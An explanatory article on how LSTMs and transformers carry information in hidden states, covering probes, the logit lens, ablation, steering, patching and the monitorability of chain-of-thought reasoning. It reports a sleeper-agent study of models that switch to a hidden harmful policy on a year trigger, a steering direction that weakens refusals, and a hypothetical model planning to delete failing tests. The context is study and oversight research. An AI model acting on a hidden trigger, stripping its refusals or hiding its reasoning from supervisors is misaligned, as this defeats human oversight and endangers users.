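# How LSTMs and transformers carry context they never write out

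## What a hidden state is and how researchers read one

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models, which write by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. The model does a great deal of arithmetic to get from the text to the probabilities, and it never prints the intermediate results, which researchers call hidden states. People now supervise AI systems partly by reading what the systems write, so how much an outsider can learn about hidden states from the printed text alone is a practical question as well as a scientific one.

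The pieces of text are tokens, meaning words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. Other languages are split into more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Their English example is "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", that token is added to the text and the model runs again, now giving "the" a probability of 0.77. Writing an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand of these runs.

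The model first looks up a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, typically several thousand in a modern model. Each layer of the model multiplies the vector by a table of numbers fixed by training (the weights), applies a simple curved function, and outputs a new vector. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The whole process, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

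### A hidden state with one number in it

The simplest network that carries context from word to word is the plain recurrent network. It takes in one token at a time and keeps a single vector as it goes. The update, which Grabocka (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, sets out in two steps, comes to

h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the vector for the current token and h_(t-1) is the hidden state from the previous token. W and U are weight matrices, b is a constant, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights stay the same at every step, while h changes. Jurafsky and Martin note that because each state feeds into the next, the state can in principle hold information about every preceding word.

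In a toy version, the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, with W = 0.8, U = 1 and b = 0. The input is 1 for a singular noun, −1 for a plural noun and 0 for anything else. We run the network on "key over there" and, separately, on "keys over there".

| Step | Word | State after "key" | State after "keys" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key / keys | tanh(1) = 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 2 | over | tanh(0.8 × 0.76) = 0.54 | −0.54 |
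| 3 | there | tanh(0.8 × 0.54) = 0.41 | −0.41 |

The last two words are the same in both texts, and both enter the network as zero, so the third state differs only because of the first word. Suppose the output step gives "was" a score of 3h and "were" a score of −3h. Softmax then gives "was" a probability of 92 percent after "key over there" and "were" a probability of 92 percent after "keys over there". If the inputs stayed at zero, the state in the "key" text would shrink to about 0.08 by the tenth word, and the probability of "was" would fall to 62 percent. The gates of an LSTM are designed to prevent this kind of forgetting.

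The value 0.41 affects the output, but the network never prints it, which is all "not written out" means. A reader also can't work out the state from the output. States of 0.41 and 0.08 both make "was" the more likely word, and even at 0.41 the network will write "were" about 8 times in 100. In real models, the output leaves out much more of the state, because each sampling step reduces a vector of several thousand numbers to one token. The model can still use the information that the token leaves out. A recurrent network passes the vector directly to the next step, and in a transformer, the design behind most current models, later positions can use vectors computed at earlier ones.

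A model can also write intermediate results into the text, and the reasoning it writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this explicit reasoning with implicit reasoning, which takes place entirely in the hidden states. The written steps can affect the answer, since the model takes them in again as input and can use them as external memory. But nothing guarantees that they match the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which they do. Monitorability, a looser and more practical notion, is the degree to which an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions or other evidence. A chain of thought that skips half the arithmetic is not very faithful, but if it contains a plan to delete the failing tests, a human supervisor can still spot the plan.

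### Five ways into a hidden state

To study information that a model never writes out, researchers have to examine its internal numbers. In one respect this is easier than neuroscience, because a neural network is a closed and fully controlled system, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A researcher with access to the network can copy or overwrite any number inside it. But several thousand raw numbers mean nothing to a human reader.

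The oldest common remedy is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a hidden state. In the toy network, the probe would be a rule that any value above zero means singular. In a real model, it is usually a weighted sum over the whole vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agent" models. Such a model behaves normally when, for example, the prompt gives the year as 2023, but follows a hidden harmful policy when the year is 2024. The researchers took the average hidden state for prompts in which the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes", and subtracted the average for prompts in which it was answered "no". They then scored new prompts by how far their hidden states pointed along that difference. The score ranked triggered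 prompts above untriggered ones more than 99 percent of the time, although the yes-and-no examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the model's own output matrix to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

scores at layer l = W_U h_l

where W_U is the output matrix and h_l is the hidden state after layer l. The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer. Teaching material from Northeastern University gives the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for which the top token runs from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet" as the layers go by. Only "trumpet" would ever reach the page. The method has an obvious weak spot, which is that it assumes a middle layer already uses the same format as the last one. Often it does not, and *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the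 Hugging Face site, warns that early layers can come out as gibberish. (The Jacobian lens is a later attempt to correct for this.)

Probes and lenses read the hidden state without changing it, while the other three tools change it partway through a forward pass and then let the computation continue.

Ablation removes something. Set the toy network's last state to 0 and "was" and "were" come out at 50 percent each, so the network can no longer make the verb agree with the noun. With a longer vector, researchers usually want to remove one piece of information and keep the rest. If a probe has found that the information lies along a direction w, they subtract the part of the state that points that way:

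h' = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). The first number has gone and the second is untouched.

Steering instead adds a vector to the state: h' = h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the size of the push. Adding −0.82 to the toy state of 0.41 changes the prediction from "was" to "were" with the same confidence. In the best-known real case, Arditi and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, took a model's average state on requests it refuses and subtracted its average state on requests it carries out. Pushing the state along this single direction strongly changed how readily the model refused.

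Patching replaces part of a state with the corresponding part from another run. Geiger and colleagues explain it with an imagined network that adds three numbers, so it outputs 6 when given (1, 2, 3). A researcher might hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at some internal location, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the value at that location, and pastes it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

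### Information that is there and information the model uses

A good probe does not prove that the model relies on what the probe found. Geiger and colleagues show this with their second adding network, which has three hidden values. For inputs i, j and k, the first value is i + j, the second is i + j + k, and the third is k. The output step gives these values weights of 0, 1 and 0, so it copies the second and ignores the others.

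On the input (1, 2, 3), the network's hidden values are 3, 6 and 3. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, which by the standard of probing confirms the hypothesis that the network computes this partial sum and then completes the addition. But patching in 9 for the first value, taken from the run on (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6. A network that added in two steps would output 12. The patch therefore shows that this network contains the partial sum but doesn't use it, a difference the probe can't detect.

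Somebody designed that network to make a point, but a trained model's hidden state may also carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues note. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that erased linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's states and then measured how much worse the model did at its main task. Erasing information that a probe could read accurately did not always hurt performance much. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a study in which adjusting the states with a probe's help improved a model's performance on number agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model used. Another study concluded that probes do not always find such features. So a probe result is a good reason to run an intervention, and for some purposes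 it is enough by itself. A detector for sleeper agents, for example, only has to go off at the right time, whether or not the model uses the direction it measures.

Another worry about probes is that a classifier with enough freedom may score well by memorising which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check called a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones. Geiger and colleagues ran this check on BERT, an early transformer that they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes for the relation between two matched words, such as the sentences' subject nouns, scored close to 100 percent at nearly every position, but their margin over the random labels was large only in the last few layers. In lower layers, the states seem to hold so much information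 about the identity of the words that a probe can memorise each pair.

Accuracy can also understate the difference between a probe's performance on real and random labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov (2020) in which a probe reached 97.5 percent accuracy on the real task and 91.9 percent on the random one. Voita and Titov also measured how many bits it takes to convey the labels with the probe's help, a measure that penalizes complex probes. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones took 470.

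Interventions need controls too, because damaging a network almost anywhere may change its output. One control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions and check that this does less harm than removing the ones in question. A better control, where the task allows it, is to predict the new output in advance. The patched adding network is convincing because it should give 12, and a network that was merely broken would be unlikely to give 12 repeatedly across many pairs of inputs. Steering results are often less convincing. Pushing along a direction can affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so it shows that the direction can influence the behaviour but not how the model ordinarily produces it.

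Negative results are even harder to interpret. If researchers remove a piece of information and the model's behavior doesn't change, the model may never have used that information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere or another way to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues caution against treating an ablation with no effect as proof that the information was unused.

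## LSTM cells that count, track quotation marks and remember grammar

The toy network with one hidden number kept "singular" for a few words and had nearly lost it by the tenth. Real recurrent networks of this plain kind had the same problem, and it did the most harm during training. After a wrong prediction, the training program sends an error signal backwards through the earlier steps to work out how much each contributed, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Every step back multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. If that product is 0.9, the signal shrinks over 100 steps to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of its original size, so a word from 100 steps ago has almost no influence on what the network learns. If the product is 1.1, the signal grows about 13,800-fold over the same distance and training becomes unstable.

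*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) reviews an analysis from Hochreiter's 1991 thesis that shows why the shrinking is hard to avoid. The logistic function, a common squashing function at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25, so any weight below 4 shrinks the signal. Larger weights don't help because they push the unit towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope drops faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it amplifies the signals from nearby words just as much.

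To keep the signal from shrinking or growing, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started with a unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing. On its own this unit works badly, because training pulls its input and output weights in conflicting directions. The input weight has to let in an important word but keep out later words that could overwrite it. The output weight has to send the stored value to the rest of the network when it is useful but hold it back when it would interfere. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber solved this by adding one gate to control what enters the unit and another to control what leaves it.

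### The gates

The now standard form of the LSTM (long short-term memory) keeps two vectors, the hidden state h and the cell state c. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply whatever passes through them. At every step, the network computes new gate values from the current token and the previous hidden state, and updates the two vectors as follows.

| Part | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
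| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f h_(t-1) + U_f x_t + b_f) | sets how much of the old cell state stays |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i h_(t-1) + U_i x_t + b_i) | sets how much new material enters |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o h_(t-1) + U_o x_t + b_o) | sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state |
| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_g h_(t-1) + U_g x_t + b_g) | proposes the new material |
| Cell state | c_t = f_t ∘ c_(t-1) + i_t ∘ g_t | keeps some of the old and adds some of the new |
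| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t) | feeds the prediction and the next step's gates |

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Since each entry has its own gates, one cell can keep its value (f near 1, i near 0) while another replaces its value (f near 0, i near 1), as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

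The 1997 design had no forget gate, so each cell always kept all of its old value. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) showed in *Learning to Forget* that this fails on a continuous stream of input where nobody marks when the state should be reset to zero, because the cell state can grow until the network breaks down. They added the forget gate so that the network could learn to clear its own cells. Training usually begins with this gate almost fully open. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that the cell would otherwise discard information before the network had learned anything.

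The forget gate determines how long a stored value lasts. At 0.99, the cell keeps about 37 percent of its value after 100 steps (0.99^100). At 0.999 it keeps about 90 percent, and at 0.9 about 0.003 percent. The error signal passed back along the cell state shrinks by the same factors, so a cell that holds a value for a long time can also be trained on errors that occur much later.

We can give the toy network such a cell by opening the input gate fully for nouns and closing it for all other words, holding the forget gate at 0.99 and leaving the output gate open. The word "key" adds 0.76 to the cell. At the tenth word the cell still holds 0.70, and the network gives "was" a probability of 97 percent, whereas the plain network's probability had dropped to 62 percent.

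The output gate can hide a cell's state from anyone trying to infer it from the text. While the gate is closed, the cell adds nothing to h, and so nothing to the current prediction. Two runs could hold opposite values in that cell and still give every possible next word the same probability until the gate opens.

How long such memories last depends on the task. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, but on artificial sequences designed to test long gaps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the reach of a well-trained LSTM as several hundred steps.

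### Counting a's and b's

An LSTM cell can also count, because it adds to its stored value without squashing it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, used a classic test from the theory of computation, in which the network must accept a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's and reject everything else. Computer scientists write these strings as a^n b^n. The solution is to keep the forget and input gates at 1 and make the candidate +1 for each "a" and −1 for each "b":

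| Token | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The string balances if the cell ends at zero. Another part of the state has to check that no "a" comes after a "b". The cell holds the exact count, but the hidden state carries very little of it. The hidden state's value is tanh(c), where c is the count. This is 0.995 at a count of 3 and 0.9993 at a count of 4, so the rest of the network can easily distinguish zero from non-zero but can hardly distinguish large counts from each other.

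To test whether training would find this solution, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM with ten cells on strings up to n = 100. The counting was clearly visible in a plot of the cell values. The network classified strings correctly up to n = 256, then began to reject balanced strings and accept strings with one "b" too many. These errors arose because gates and candidates come close to 1 without reaching it. In an illustration from Weiss and colleagues, an "a" raises the cell by 0.99 while a "b" lowers it by only 0.98. The error would then amount to a whole "b" at n = 98, so the trained network's increases and decreases must have been closer in size than that. On the harder pattern a^n b^n c^n, which takes two counters, an LSTM trained up to n = 50 worked up to n = 100.

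The researchers ran the same tests on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM that many people had treated as nearly equivalent. A GRU has no separate cell state. Its new hidden state is a weighted average of the old one and a candidate, both between −1 and 1, so no entry can grow past 1 to keep a count. It can still count a little in very small steps, but these are hard to learn and to keep accurate. The trained GRU failed within its training range, accepting strings with one extra "b" once n passed 38. On random test strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM got 100 percent right and the GRU got 87 percent.

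*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) backs this up with a proof that GRUs with finite-precision numbers can do exactly what finite automata can, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no counter. An LSTM on a real computer also has a limit. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the number unchanged, so even a perfect counter stops there. But text is unlikely to reach that limit, while the GRU was already making mistakes at 39.

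The difference between LSTMs and GRUs in exact counting hardly shows in ordinary language modelling. In a 2015 comparison on *War and Peace*, the best GRU had a test loss of 1.077 and the best LSTM 1.082 (lower is better), and both clearly beat plain recurrent networks. Exact counting may matter more for text with deep nesting. Weiss and colleagues point out that earlier systems that wrote out sentence structure in brackets had used LSTMs rather than GRUs, and suspect this was no coincidence.

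### Quotation marks, indentation and opinions

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015), the source of the *War and Peace* comparison, examined whether LSTM cells develop recognisable jobs, such as counting, without being trained to do them. The researchers trained LSTMs only to predict the next character, in either Tolstoy's novel or the source code of the Linux kernel. They then coloured each character of a text according to the value of a single cell.

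One cell's value started high on every line and fell slowly until the line break, so it roughly tracked the position in the line. Another cell switched on only inside quotation marks. In the models trained on code, some cells responded to comments and strings, one responded to the condition after "if", and another responded more strongly as the indentation deepened.

The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training had sent error signals back over only 100 characters at a time. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on short quotations and then generalized to longer ones. That is plausible because a rule like "hold this value until the closing mark" has no length built into it. Several forget gates also stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, which let their cells keep most of their stored value from one character to the next.

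Most cells showed nothing this clear. In a May 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5 percent of them had learned something interesting and interpretable. He called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state spreads most of its information over many numbers. His estimate came from looking at coloured text, which can't establish that the network relies on a given cell. The paper has firmer evidence that long-range information of some kind affected the predictions. On both texts, the LSTM beat a model that looked up the preceding 20 characters in a 3-gigabyte table, though the largest LSTM files were only 11 megabytes. The LSTM did especially well on special characters that depend on distant context.

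The quotation cell tracks whether a quotation is open, which a reader can also work out from the text. The text doesn't show whether the network keeps track of this, or for how long, though a mistake occasionally gives a hint. An LSTM that Karpathy and Johnson had trained on the source of an algebraic geometry textbook opened a "proof" and, several lines later, closed it as a "lemma". Karpathy suggested that the network had forgotten which of the two it was writing.

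In most of these cases, the information concerns the form of the text, but *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a unit that tracks sentiment, which is closer to meaning. The researchers trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, none of them labelled as positive or negative. Training took about a month. They then ran film reviews from the IMDB site through the network and trained a simple classifier on its final cell states. The classifier told positive reviews from negative ones with 92.88 percent accuracy using all 4,096 units, and with 92.30 percent accuracy using a threshold on one particular unit.

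Radford and colleagues conclude that this one number holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment. The two accuracies don't quite establish that, because other units could carry copies of the same information, and adding them to the classifier would help just as little. The researchers also fixed the unit's value while the model was writing. The model produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" when the unit was held at its positive value, and complaints when it was held at its negative value. The control was imperfect, since some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, but it shows that the unit can influence the text.

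The unit followed the opinion in the current passage more than that of the whole review. On long Yelp reviews, the full model gained little from extra labelled examples, and with all of the data it scored slightly below a simple classifier based on common phrases (95.22 percent against 95.64). Radford and colleagues suspect that a model working byte by byte focuses on the last few sentences. They also note that restaurant reviews cover things like hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews seldom mention.

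### Carrying the subject's number to the verb

The toy sentence about keys is a simple version of a standard test of subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb must agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. *Under the Hood* (2018) used probes to track the subject's number through an LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched for the individual units that carry this information.

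Their model had learned from Wikipedia, with no special training in agreement, and had two layers of 650 units each. For each sentence, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the right form of the verb than to the wrong one. Then they repeated the test 1,300 times, each time with one unit fixed at zero. Only two units, 776 and 988, mattered much.

| Sentence type | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
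|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than 10 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so without unit 776 the model did no better than chance on plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and unit 988 did the same job for singular subjects. Removing either unit lowered accuracy for one grammatical number but not the other, a pattern that general damage to the network would not produce. The main results also held in models trained from different random starting points.

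The gates show how the two units work. At a plural subject, the input gate of unit 776 opens and its forget gate clears the old value. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate stays nearly shut, so the singular "car" can't overwrite the plural number stored at "boys". The output gate opens just before the verb. The input gate closes a little late after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues tentatively connect this delay with compound nouns, where the second noun sets the number.

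The gates need a signal for when the subject begins and when its verb arrives. The researchers trained a regression to predict, from the hidden states, how deeply each word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure, and unit 1150 was one of the units it relied on most. This unit's activity stays high from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and then drops sharply. Its connections to the number units are among the most extreme in the network, and while it is active they push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. Removing the whole group of structure-tracking units hurt agreement in most of the sentence types with an intervening noun. However, the evidence for unit 1150's particular role comes from its activity and connections, and is somewhat weaker than the ablation evidence for units 776 and 988.

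Removing either number unit had no effect on simple sentences such as "the boy greets", even though the information was certainly in use. Ten other units also encode number, but only that of the latest noun, so they switch from singular to plural as soon as "cars" appears. That is good enough for short sentences. Removing all ten reduced performance on the simple sentences significantly more than removing randomly chosen sets of ten.

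The long-range and short-range units can conflict. Lakretz and colleagues informally observed that the long-range units nearly always held the right grammatical number, even when the model went on to give the wrong verb a higher probability, and they suspect interference from the short-range units. A wrong verb, or a proof that ends as a lemma, therefore does not show that the network had lost the information. One cell may still have held the right value while others outweighed it.

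### Soil moisture in a model of rivers

Language models process text full of grammar and opinion, so it's perhaps unsurprising that their states contain both. Hydrology offers a test case in which the hidden quantity appears in neither the input nor the output. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from a year of daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, along with fixed facts about each catchment such as soil type and topography. The LSTM was never given measurements of soil moisture or snow depth, nor was it trained to predict them.

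A river's flow does depend on both. Rain on dry ground soaks in, while rain on wet ground runs off, and snow that falls in January may reach the river in March. The researchers fitted linear probes to the cell states, with the same weights for all catchments, to see whether they could recover these stores of water. For soil moisture, the median correlation with a standard reference dataset was 0.85 in the top 7 centimetres, about 0.9 in the next two layers, and 0.77 between one and three metres down. For snow depth, in the 33 catchments with enough snow to matter, it was 0.84. (The paper equates this with 84 percent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to about 71 percent.)

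Much of Britain gets wet and dry at the same time, so a probe can reach a high correlation with little information about the particular catchment. Lees and colleagues therefore ran two controls. When they trained the probe to predict one catchment's soil moisture from another catchment's states, the correlation for the second soil layer fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they shifted the data by 180 days, it fell to 0.26. So the states carry a lot of information about the season and recent weather, and some, though less, about the particular catchment. The probe also recovered changes in moisture much better than absolute levels, although a more flexible probe could recover the levels too.

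A weather-driven model produced the reference dataset, so the probes recovered that model's estimate of the soil. The median correlation with satellite-based estimates was lower, at 0.64. Lees and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the LSTM represents the stores of water a hydrologist would expect. The cell state contains an estimate of soil moisture that doesn't appear in the forecast of river flow. But the probes only read the states, so it is still unclear how much the predicted flow depends on the directions they found.

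### How far back the state reaches

An LSTM's state is the same size after ten words as after ten thousand. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the earlier text still affected an LSTM's predictions. They cut, shuffled or replaced that text and recorded how much worse the predictions became. They used an LSTM language model that was strong for its time and tested it on text from the *Wall Street Journal* and Wikipedia.

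When Khandelwal and colleagues cut off everything beyond the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or the last 250 of Wikipedia, the model's perplexity (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word) rose by only about 1 percent. On average, the model used about 200 tokens. Within that range, the state kept less detail about words further back. Shuffling or reversing all the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the predictions. Replacing those words with random text made the predictions worse, so the state still carried some information about which words had occurred, which the researchers describe as a rough sense of the topic.

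How much context the model used also depended on the word it was predicting. For "the" and similar words, it used only about the last 10 tokens, but for rare words it used more than 200. These figures probably overstate slightly how much context the model needs, because it had never seen damaged text in training.

An ordered memory of 50 tokens is consistent with a cell that tracked a quotation for 230 characters, because 230 characters is only about 40 English words. It is also consistent with artificial tasks in which LSTMs bridged gaps of 1,000 steps. In those tasks the network could devote its cells to a few items whose importance never varied, whereas in a newspaper any of the last thousand words might matter later, though most won't.

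Khandelwal and colleagues found evidence that distant words contained useful information that the LSTM wasn't using. They added a cache, which stores earlier words with their hidden states and raises the probability of an old word when the current state resembles the stored one. The cache was especially helpful for words that had last appeared more than 50 tokens back. Without it, replacing those distant occurrences with other words made no difference to the prediction. Making the hidden state larger or smaller changed the overall quality of the predictions but not this pattern of context use, which suggests that the state's size was not the only obstacle. They found the same pattern when they varied how far back training sent its error signals.

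### A whole sentence in one vector

The fixed-size state had to hold more for translation, because translating a sentence takes more than a rough sense of its topic. The first neural translation systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to read the source sentence into a single vector, and a second, the decoder, to write the translation from that vector. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reported that translation quality dropped quickly as sentences got longer.

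*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) includes an English sentence that defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The paper's fixed-vector system, which used gated units similar to the GRU, translated the first half well, but towards the end the French made the right depend on "son état de santé", his state of health. The French reads fluently, so a reader without the English original could not tell that the vector, or the decoder's use of it, had failed to preserve the doctor's status.

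Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. In their system, the encoder reads the source in both directions and keeps a vector for every word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors, a mechanism they called attention. They tested the system on 3,003 English sentences using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 26.75, compared with 17.82 for the fixed-vector system, when both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored higher than that fixed-vector system, at 21.50.

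The gain was greatest on long sentences. The fixed-vector system got much worse as length increased, while the better attention model showed no decline even at 50 words or more. The fixed-vector system's encoder read the source in only one direction, so attention may not account for the whole gain. But Bahdanau and colleagues' decoder no longer had to work from a single vector, since their system stored one for every word of the source.

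## Where a transformer keeps its context

In Bahdanau and colleagues' system, recurrent networks still produced the stored vectors. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, also for translation, and it has no recurrence. It keeps vectors for every token and moves information between positions only through attention. Because the computation at one position doesn't have to wait for the previous position to finish, a computer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which it cannot do with an LSTM.

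### One token on its way up

Take the token "there" in "keys over there". The model looks up its embedding, a vector of perhaps 8,192 numbers, and this becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward part, which works on one position at a time. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, write the two additions like this for networks built on the transformer's plan:

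x_t ← x_t + O · (y_1, …, y_H)

x_t ← x_t + W · ReLU(U x̃_t)

Here x_t is the residual stream at position t, and x̃_t is the same vector rescaled to a standard size. O, W and U are weight matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors y_1 to y_H come from the attention heads, which run side by side. Each head has its own matrices Q, K and V, and uses them to compute a query, a key and a value at every position:

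q_t = Q x̃_t,  k_t = K x̃_t,  v_t = V x̃_t

y_t = Σ a_ts v_s, summed over s ≤ t, with a_ts = softmax(q_t · k_s / √d)

The attention head takes the dot product of the query at position t with the key at each position up to t, then divides each result by the square root of the key's length d. It turns these scores into weights with softmax and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Later positions are left out because they don't exist yet when the model is writing.

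Suppose that, in the toy sentence, a head gives every noun a score of 6 and every other word a score of 0, and the value is 1 for a singular noun, −1 for a plural noun and 0 for anything else. At "there", the weight on "keys" is e^6 / (e^6 + 2), or 99.5 percent, so the head adds about −0.995 to the stream. At the tenth word the weight is still 97.8 percent, whereas by then the plain recurrent network had kept about a tenth of its original value and the LSTM cell about nine tenths. The head's weight on the noun falls as the number of competing words grows, regardless of how far back the noun is. With 999 competing words it falls to 29 percent, unless training has made the noun's score higher.

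The feedforward part might then combine "plural subject" with "a verb comes next" to make "were" more likely. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, early results stay in the sum unless a later layer cancels them. This is also why the logit lens works as well as it does.

Some recent models change the residual stream. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, DeepSeek V4 widens it, while Kimi K3 lets a layer weight the outputs of earlier layers by importance. In both models, information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

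### 240 kilobytes and 17.6 bits

To write a new token, every attention head needs the keys and values from all earlier positions. Those never change once the model has computed them, since no position reads from later ones, so the program stores them. This store is the KV cache. Consider a model with 60 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, where each key and each value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

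60 × 8 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes

That is about 240 KB per token, or 32 GB for a text of 131,072 tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching figure of 128 MB for one such layer at 32,000 tokens.

Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM had 1,300 units, each with a hidden value and a cell value. It therefore stores 2,600 numbers, or 5.2 KB at the same precision, however long the text is. The transformer's cache takes up 47 times as much memory for a single token.

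A written token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most log2(200,000) = 17.6 bits, while the cache entry for the same position has almost two million bits. Most tokens carry far less than 17.6 bits because they are predictable. For example, when "all" follows "So long and thanks for" with a probability of 0.44, it carries about 1.2 bits.

These figures compare only storage. The cache takes up two million bits per word, but anyone with the weights and the text can recompute all of it, so it adds no information to them. It stores the results of earlier computation, such as which noun is the subject or what a pronoun refers to.

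### Up and to the right

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with the text running from left to right and the layers stacked from bottom to top. A head in layer 20 at position 50 reads keys and values computed from the residual streams after layer 19 at positions 1 to 50. Information therefore moves up, or up and to the right, but can't move down. If layer 40 produces a result that only the weights in layer 15 could use, layer 15 can't receive it at that position or any later one.

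The exception is a written token. The last layer's output determines the next token's probabilities, the program picks a token, and that token's embedding enters at the bottom of the next column. In an ordinary transformer this is the only route from a late layer back to an early one, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out. (Looped models can open other routes, and *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes one that runs through the cache.)

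This limits serial work, in which each step needs the result of the step before. A long text gives a transformer a lot of room for parallel computation, because every position has its own stream. But each move to the right also uses up a layer, so a chain of dependent steps can pass through at most 60 layers between one written token and the next. Writing a token lets the computation start again at the first layer. With a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, the same model can put 60,000 layers in sequence, as long as anything that has to get from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next fits in a token. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures in which long serial work has to pass through written tokens, all else being equal, because supervisors can read them.

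### Counting the steps between words

The number of layers is a crude measure of serial work, because some layers do more than others and designers of new architectures may not agree on what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore borrowed a measure from the theory of circuits. They break the computation into simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations along the longest path that doesn't pass through anything a person could read.

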